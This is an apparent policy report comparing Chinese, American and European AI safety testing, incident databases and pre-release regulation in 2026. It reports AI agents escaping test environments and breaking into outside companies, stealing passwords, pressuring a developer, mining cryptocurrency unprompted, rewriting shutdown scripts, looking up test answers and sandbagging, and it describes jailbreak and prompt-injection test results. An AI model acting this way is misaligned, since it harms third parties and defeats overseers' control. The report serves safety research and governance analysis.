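The model has no variable for a team's nationality or political system, but it partly supports the claim about challengers. When two teams each know only their own capability and *e* is 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, while one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team takes more risk, as Drexel and Kelley would expect. But the stronger team, which also cut safety for fear of being overtaken, still wins by 0.4 to 0.2, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

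A close race is especially dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. If an American team is ahead, Chinese progress increases the danger by shrinking that team's lead, which makes it less careful.

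These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that only its AI can cause a disaster. Real companies can share a market, and a trailing company's product can hurt people too, so the model cannot predict the number of car crashes or deleted emails. It also assumes that cutting safety always helps a team win, which Tse disputes. If unsafe products lose customers or fail official tests, companies have less incentive to cut safety, or none.

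Beliefs about a rival also matter outside the model. Tse says some Americans justify their own haste by claiming that China doesn't care about safety. Sheehan wants leaders in the two countries to exchange information about safety practices, warning that without it each side will assume the other is reckless. This is consistent with the table, where the information that adds to the danger is about capability.

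In Webster's interview, Drexel supports restricting China's access to chips to limit dangerous capabilities. In the model with known capabilities, a larger American lead would allow the leader to be more careful, but greater enmity would make it less careful. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

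## What incident records and risk tests show

Two public databases collect AI incidents from around the world, and a few organisations have run the same safety tests on Chinese and American models. Neither gives an accident rate per use, but both can be used to test parts of Drexel and Kelley's argument, including the idea that Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

### How the databases count

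The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which records harms and near misses. Its editors work mainly from published reports, which anyone can submit. According to AI News, the database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The numbers editors assign to new records show that the pace has kept increasing.

| Period | New records | Average per month |
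|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

These periods show when editors added a record, which may be long after the event. For example, one record added in mid-2026 concerns Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023.

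The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of editors to compile its records, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model divides the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. A third model writes a summary and assigns a country. This process narrows about 1,000 events a day to around ten incidents or hazards.

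The monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Its public page, OECD's *AIM*, showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in total in mid-September 2026, but a version with entries from two days later showed about 17,048. Totals can fall when the software merges or reclassifies old entries, so small changes in the total mean little.

Both databases have grown, but so has news about AI. The OECD says that incidents and hazards have declined as a share of all AI news. That share is a crude substitute for the rate of incidents per use, because news coverage doesn't rise in step with use, but it doesn't suggest that AI is becoming more accident-prone.

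A newer count covers only AI systems that escape human control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 such events in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, so the increase may be partly due to more people looking for such events.

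### Which countries appear in the records

The AI Incident Database has no field for the country where an incident happened. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that most of the database's records involve systems made by American companies. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, does record countries, but all three depend mostly on English-language sources, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out.

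Ranking countries by their number of incident records would be misleading. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July. Fifteen of the first 122 concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Only two of the 122 describe accidents in mainland China. In one, a humanoid robot kicked a boy at a public demonstration in Xinjiang. In the other, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, and the city suspended the service.

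Kosovo was so prominent because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. A similar search of Chinese local news would probably add many records for China.

The OECD monitor does assign entries to countries, with odd results. Of 17 entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, it assigned eight to the United States and two to China. Five of the eight American entries were hazards, including two separate ones about company leaders' calls to slow AI development. One of the Chinese entries was a warning from the minister of state security about foreign use of AI, with no harm reported. The monitor assigned an entry about security breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to Israel, although both companies are American.

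Such entries can make a cautious country look dangerous. If officials issue many warnings, as Chinese agencies did about OpenClaw, each warning can be recorded as a new hazard. It is also unclear which country an incident should count toward. The AI Incident Database includes a stabbing at a Finnish school that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. This incident would count toward Finland if sorted by location, but toward the United States if sorted by developer.

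### Why Chinese incidents are harder to find

An incident enters a database only after someone recognises that AI was involved, a journalist or official reports it, and an editor or a program finds the report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the biases at each stage multiply.

In a hypothetical example, AI harms 1,000 people in each of two countries. In the first, people recognise AI's role in 50% of cases, journalists report 20% of those, and the database picks up 50% of the reports, leaving 50 records. In the second, the three shares are 40%, 10% and 10%, leaving four records. Judged by these records, the first country appears more than 12 times as dangerous, although AI harmed the same number of people in both.

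Language and censorship both reduce China's share of recorded incidents. In September 2026, the language filter on the OECD monitor offered Arabic, English, French and German, but not Chinese. Censorship acts earlier, by removing reports before a monitor can collect them, and it is uneven. The Xiaomi deaths became national news, while posts about the similar Aito crash disappeared. Officials have the most reason to hide the most serious incidents, so some of those may be missing from the records.

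A company's fame also affects how many of its incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. OpenAI has more incidents than any other company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent, partly because ChatGPT has so many users. Dividing incidents by usage would correct for this, but no database has comparable usage figures for the two countries.

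Except for heavier use of American products, these distortions all either hide harm in China or exaggerate America's share, so the databases cannot show which country's AI is safer.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. China has no equivalent rule for frontier models, but the CAC's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also cover those involving AI.

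| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Network operators | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models |
| What they must report | Cybersecurity incidents above a set size, such as direct losses of more than 5 million yuan | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Catastrophic harm, injury or death from loss of control or stolen models, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
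| Deadline | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| What the public learns | No regular publication | No regular publication | An anonymised summary each year from 2027 |

China has the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents, but its rules focus on damage to networks and data. A chatbot could give deadly medical advice without causing a cybersecurity incident. Chinese carmakers have a more specific duty to report crashes involving driver assistance. For frontier models, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes the legal scholar Zhang Linghan as saying that Chinese regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

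The definitions would also lead to different national totals for the same events. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and nobody was hurt, the break-in would fit the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly easily. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes injury or death, so the developer would probably have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. In China, whether the break-in counted would depend on how much damage it did.

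These systems are more useful to governments than to outside researchers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases hold only what journalists publish or people volunteer. A regulator, however, can ask a developer for the internal records that explain a failure.

### Dangerous capability and weak safeguards

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems because a tester can give every model the same questions. But two kinds of test are easy to confuse. Capability tests measure how much a model could help with a task such as a cyberattack if nothing restrained it. Safeguard tests measure how often the model refuses to help and how easily a user can get round the refusal.

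A very capable model can be dangerous even if it refuses 99 harmful requests in 100, and a model that knows little chemistry may be harmless without any safeguards. American models could therefore do more damage than Chinese ones even if the Chinese models have weaker safeguards.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that Brian Tse founded, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia runs published tests on hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each field it gives a model one score for capability and another for safety, then combines them in a risk index that rises with capability and falls with better safeguards.

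In the year before the first report, the highest risk index for any model rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low indices in all four fields. Hacking risk in three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, peaked early and then fell. This supports the view that some Chinese developers had taken fewer precautions, but it also shows that they could reduce a risk while continuing to release models quickly.

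Concordia AI's later findings are more worrying, though they aren't specific to China. Its *AI Safety in China* reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New versions of an index often change the tests or the scale, so the rise doesn't show that the danger itself has multiplied unless Concordia retested the older models in the same way.

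Concordia also works with some of the companies it rates. In November 2026, it published a guide with Z.ai to managing the risks of open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This work gives Concordia a reason to rate Chinese developers leniently, which makes its favourable results for GPT and Claude more convincing.

### American government tests

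The strongest evidence of weak safeguards in Chinese models comes from CAISI, the American government testing body. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1) with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison used 19 tests, some of them private.

One test used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, the updated R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, agents did ordinary tasks while reading material that contained hidden malicious instructions. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulations, some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords.

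The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, without the separate risk control system that DeepSeek uses on its own service. That is a fair test of what people can do with an open model, but a less fair test of DeepSeek's chatbot. The updated R1 was also a few months older than GPT-5, the newest American model in the comparison.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls against China. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The department therefore had a political interest in the result. But CAISI published its methods and numbers, and Concordia's index is consistent with its findings.

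CAISI's later assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K3 focused on capability and placed these models behind the American frontier. That lag limits the worst damage a Chinese model can do through hacking, but it is less reassuring if anyone can download the model, remove its protections and wait a few months for the next one.

Safeguards on American models can fail too. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that unlocked the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. They had special access to the reasoning of the model's safety monitor. The head of the testing team said attackers without that access could still find the jailbreaks, but more slowly.

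### Chinese tests

CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. In its published results, it rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The detailed results resemble CAISI's findings. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models refused less than 40% of the time against more advanced jailbreaks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to turn existing code to malicious purposes.

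CAICT did not test American models, so its results show that Chinese safeguards were weak, but not whether they were weaker than American ones. CAICT says that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, for example, it found "sensitive" material in 6% of R1's reasoning.

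CAICT has mixed interests. It is part of a ministry that promotes AI, and it relies on companies to sign up for its tests, after which it issues certificates. Companies could register for the 2026 round in June and July. CAICT names few of the models behind its results, which may encourage companies to take part but prevents customers from avoiding the worst products.

CAICT has also varied what it tests. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for signs of power-seeking or hostility to humanity. An update a year later covered only hallucinations. In one such test, all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding, who writes ChinAI, first concluded that the programme was shrinking, but corrected himself after finding its tests of coding models.

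A test that includes models from both countries shows no clear national ranking. *DeepSight* (2026) scores 14 models on severe risks, using categories from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking came first with 74.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 73.6% and GPT-5.2 with 73.1%. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, came last, about 13 percentage points behind the leader.

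Scores varied widely from one risk to another. Kimi K2 Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score for manipulation. DeepSeek's R1 did best in a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability) but worst in a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The overall ranking therefore depends on how the risks are weighted, and a tester from either country could choose weights that favour its own models.

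The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit flaws in the tests. A good score from any tester may therefore show how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Incidents inside AI laboratories

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Andrey, who writes the newsletter *Last Week in AI*, lists cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, all within about a month.

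In the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and took internal data and passwords. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI later traced the events to 7 May, ten weeks before the disclosure, and admitted that the models had also attacked accounts on four other services. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to keep its records.

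OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks and said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed findings. The disclosure was unusually full, but it came only after the victim had made the attack public.

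Anthropic disclosed Claude's three break-ins at other organisations on 30 July, and blamed internet access that an outside testing company had left on. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also got out of a test and attacked another company.

On 4 August, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July test, including an attempt to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. The developer refused, and AISI said that no harm resulted. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. It found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs.

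AISI's result was one run in 12, compared with about one in 47,000 in Anthropic's own review. The rates differ mostly because few of Anthropic's test runs gave a model a chance to reach a real system. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use.

The two Chinese cases were less harmful, as far as is known. On 7 August, the company Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3 had got onto the internet during a test and looked up the answers to its task, but had not attacked anyone else. Earlier, an Alibaba-linked team found that ROME, an agent it was training, had used the training computers to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The team first suspected an ordinary security breach. It described the episode in its technical paper at the end of 2025, added safety examples to the training and wrote that current agents remained seriously deficient in safety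 and control.

This list includes only incidents that became public, so it doesn't show that American laboratories have more accidents. OpenAI's case became public because the victim was an outside company, while ROME used its developers' own computers. If the ROME team had left the episode out of its paper, outsiders might never have heard about it. American models are also better at hacking, so the same loss of control can do more damage.

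The disclosed cases are a small part of the total, even in the United States. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had found at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents, most of which caused no known real-world harm. Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asks readers to imagine the reaction if a Chinese model had done what OpenAI's did. No Chinese company has published a comparable total, so the two countries' incident counts can't yet be compared.

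### Which versions of the claim hold up

The data best support the limited claim that DeepSeek's open models were much easier to misuse in 2025 than the leading American ones. CAICT found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models but did not compare them with foreign ones. Haste is one possible cause. Others include a shortage of chips for testing, filing rules that focus on political content, and the choice to release weights. Concordia found improvement in several Chinese model families, which suggests that the gap is not permanent.

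The worst known failures of control in 2026 came from American models, at companies with published safety policies and large safety teams. This contradicts the stronger claim that the worst known failures come from China. It fits another version of the argument, that the danger comes from moving fast at the frontier in any country, but does not prove it, because American companies also disclose more.

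It is still partly unclear whether faster adoption brings more accidents. Recorded incidents are increasing with use, as expected, but their share of AI news is falling in the OECD's data, which does not support the idea that the rate is rising too. Too little is known about the number of incidents and the amount of use in China to calculate a rate there. Drexel and Kelley's prediction about catastrophes is even harder to test, because neither country has had an AI accident on the scale they describe.

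## Safety checks before release in China, the United States and Europe

If developers in Hangzhou, San Francisco and Paris each finished an equally capable frontier model in late 2026, the Hangzhou company could not open its chatbot to the Chinese public until officials had tried it. The other two could launch at home without permission, but European law would require the Paris company to look for dangers that Chinese officials rarely test for, and California would require the San Francisco company to publish a safety policy and follow it.

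Each cell in the table lists legal duties first, then promises or known practice. The European column also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

| Step | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rules on data, none on dangerous capabilities. Developers disclose little. | No federal duty. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy. | Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks throughout. |
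| Dangerous-capability tests | No duty. DeepSeek promised them in December 2026. | California enforces the tests a developer has promised. Leading companies run them regularly. | Required for the most powerful models. |
| Outside evaluation | Officials test public chatbots, mainly for content. DeepSeek has paid for a broader evaluation. | Voluntary. Some developers give government and private testers access. | A voluntary code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions. |
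| Publication | No duty to publish test results. | California requires a summary of risk assessments. | Under the code, a report to regulators and, where needed, a public summary. |
| Release | Public chatbots need an accepted filing. Z.ai once delayed a model's weights for two weeks. | No general permission needed. Anthropic has withheld a model. | No permission needed, but signatories of the code report first. |
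| Withdrawal | Officials can suspend a service. | No general power, but a federal directive led Anthropic to suspend two models. | The European Commission can order a recall. |

### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, the results that count as crossing a threshold, and the safeguards it will then add. For instance, a developer might decide that if a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, the company will block such requests and protect the weights from theft before launch. Deciding this early helps because, by the time of the tests, the company has already paid for the training and a rival may be about to launch.

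Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the third frontier company to publish such a policy. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

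American companies sometimes hold back for safety reasons. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training internally to meet its safety standards.

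### Europe and the United States differ

The EU's AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk if training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers must test these models, including by trying to break their safeguards, and reduce the risks they find.

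A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Zhang and colleagues list the four dangers it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories divide risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond any current model, and the developer estimates when its own models will reach it. Developers that don't sign must prove compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

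California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The state does not set the thresholds, so a company can comply by following a weak policy. Signatories of the EU code promise a "state-of-the-art" policy, which the code defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). New York passed a law similar to California's in December 2025.

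The US federal government requires no safety tests before release. The Trump administration has called for a "light touch" and tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, Gizmodo reports. Zhang and colleagues think a December 2025 executive order generally cannot override state laws without an act of Congress.

However, the administration has intervened in individual releases. Shortly before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Anthropic abruptly suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a federal export control directive, according to the South China Morning Post. Later that month, officials were still debating how to release the two models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. The administration has also considered reviewing models before release. Gizmodo suspects the aim would be to make the models comply with the government's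 wishes, a complaint that critics usually make about China.

Laws that set thresholds by computing power may miss efficient Chinese models. California's law covers models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 exceeds both thresholds and GPT-5 only the European one, while the Chinese models R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking exceed neither. The main training of DeepSeek's V4 falls just below the European threshold, though later training stages also count and may have pushed it over.

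### Chinese promises and guidance

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a model. According to Zhang and colleagues, an updated version in July 2025 added a pledge to assess misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The commitments are weaker than a frontier safety policy because they set no test result at which a company must stop.

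Companies updated these promises at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association at the French AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing bodies and cannot delay a release. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The new organisation gained 29 founding members in July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

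TC260's safety governance frameworks contain more detail. The standards committee has issued a new version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, because the first mainly listed risks and principles. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, such as a way to restore an earlier version of the system if a new one causes problems. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

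TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses agents at length and describes several dangers that American laboratories had reported. Models have rewritten shutdown scripts to keep working, hidden their abilities from testers, and broken out of test environments into real systems. TC260 also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It still calls innovation the "first priority", and describes preventing risk as the framework's starting point and goal.

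The frameworks are only guidance, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, says regulators may use the latest one as a benchmark. Even the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding duties for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is a regulator, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy, a risk framework for developers to adopt. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. Under it, a developer predicts a model's capabilities before training, tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. As the model nears a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a red line, such as making harmful biological agents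 easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities?

Judging by published evidence, American laboratories tested for dangerous capabilities more systematically than Chinese ones in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish frontier safety policies. Compliance was uneven worldwide, but AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results. Chinese companies may therefore have done more testing than they disclosed, but customers and regulators abroad could not verify it.

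The difference narrowed in 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an outside organization, to evaluate V4 Pro 0813, an August update of its largest model, but had no say in the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five fields. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

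The model's safeguards were weaker. When attackers adapted their methods to its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% when the filters were on. Concordia urges caution about this result because the model often identified the situation as a test.

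Concordia published its findings in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name. Its evaluation also compared the model with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. The evaluation therefore informed later decisions but could not have been a condition of this model's release.

On 3 December, a week after Concordia published its findings, DeepSeek set out its policy for releasing weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

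| Tier | Capability in the field | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, added safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

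DeepSeek will test every open model in all four fields without its server-side filters. It also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. Approval for a chatbot will no longer automatically cover the model's weights. These promises are substantial and more specific than those of 2024.

However, the tiers are flawed because they depend on what competitors have released. If another company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, DeepSeek can put a slightly weaker model of its own in L1. The argument for this is that a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available to download. But if every developer reasons this way, the most careless one can set the standard for all of them. Based on Concordia's results, V4 Pro 0813 would probably fall into L1 in every field, so its behaviour during shutdown tests alone would not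 have sent it to the committee.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product. Outside experts join only when needed. 刘 doubts that companies will always enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. The same doubt applies to American companies' policies, though California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its published promises.

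Safety practices remain uneven among other Chinese developers. Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department by October 2026. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives results for hacking and none for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. American companies still test more broadly and have done so for longer, although the 2026 break-ins show that extensive testing can cause harm.

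### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's main precaution with GLM-5.3 was to delay releasing the weights. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold them back for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

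Z.ai says in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it intended some improvement and was apparently surprised by how large it was.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
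| Developing attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 level with the American models at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into working attacks. This supports Z.ai's case for release, because defenders mostly need the first skill while attackers need both. But GLM-5.3's score for developing attacks was more than double that of GLM-5.2, from about two months earlier.

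Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified holding back weights on safety grounds before Z.ai did so, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The two-week delay may be enough to fix some of them, but many organisations take longer to install fixes. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The limits on access have since ended, and anyone can download the weights.

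### Why open weights are harder to withdraw

Anthropic could cut off users at once when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3 because it is an open-weight model that users can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) see this problem in all open-weight models. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run.

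Repairs don't reach those copies unless their owners install them. People who run a model themselves also lack the filters on its developer's servers. In Concordia's tests of V4 Pro 0813, those filters raised resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

An open model therefore needs more testing before release than a closed one, since its developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Until recently, the companies releasing the strongest open models tested less than those releasing closed ones. However, as TC260 points out in its latest framework, outsiders find it hard to check the safeguards of closed models and must largely trust the developer.

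### More checks, or checks for the wrong dangers?

Chinese regulators have more power to check models before release than their American and European counterparts, none of which is required to test a model before the public can use it. The Chinese procedure also covers hundreds of small developers that the European and Californian thresholds exclude.

But the critics have the better case on the most severe risks. The filing tests assess a chatbot's answers, so officials could approve V4 Pro without discovering that it rewrites shutdown scripts. That behaviour appears only when a model has a task and the tools to carry it out. The EU code calls for tests under these conditions, and California requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model could evade their control.

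Western law also has gaps. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, defined as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One patient's death from a chatbot's advice would fall far below that threshold, while China's standard includes at least a few questions about health. None of the three regulatory systems required OpenAI to get official approval before running the tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

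China could close its gap using the system it already has. The CAC can delay a launch, and TC260 sets numerical pass marks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier safety policies compulsory. Models whose weights are published for download are harder to address, because the filing procedure concerns services to the Chinese public. Tech Policy Press infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce tiered rules for such models.

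## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and China's response

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said that safety work could no longer keep up with their models, and that the models should improve more slowly. They called this pacing. The most detailed plan for pacing relied on keeping China behind, and most official Chinese criticism was about that part.

### From an employee letter to a training delay

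In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives at Anthropic said that safety might require deliberately slower development. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a public statement asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

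Anthropic was also trying to slow China. In mid-July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

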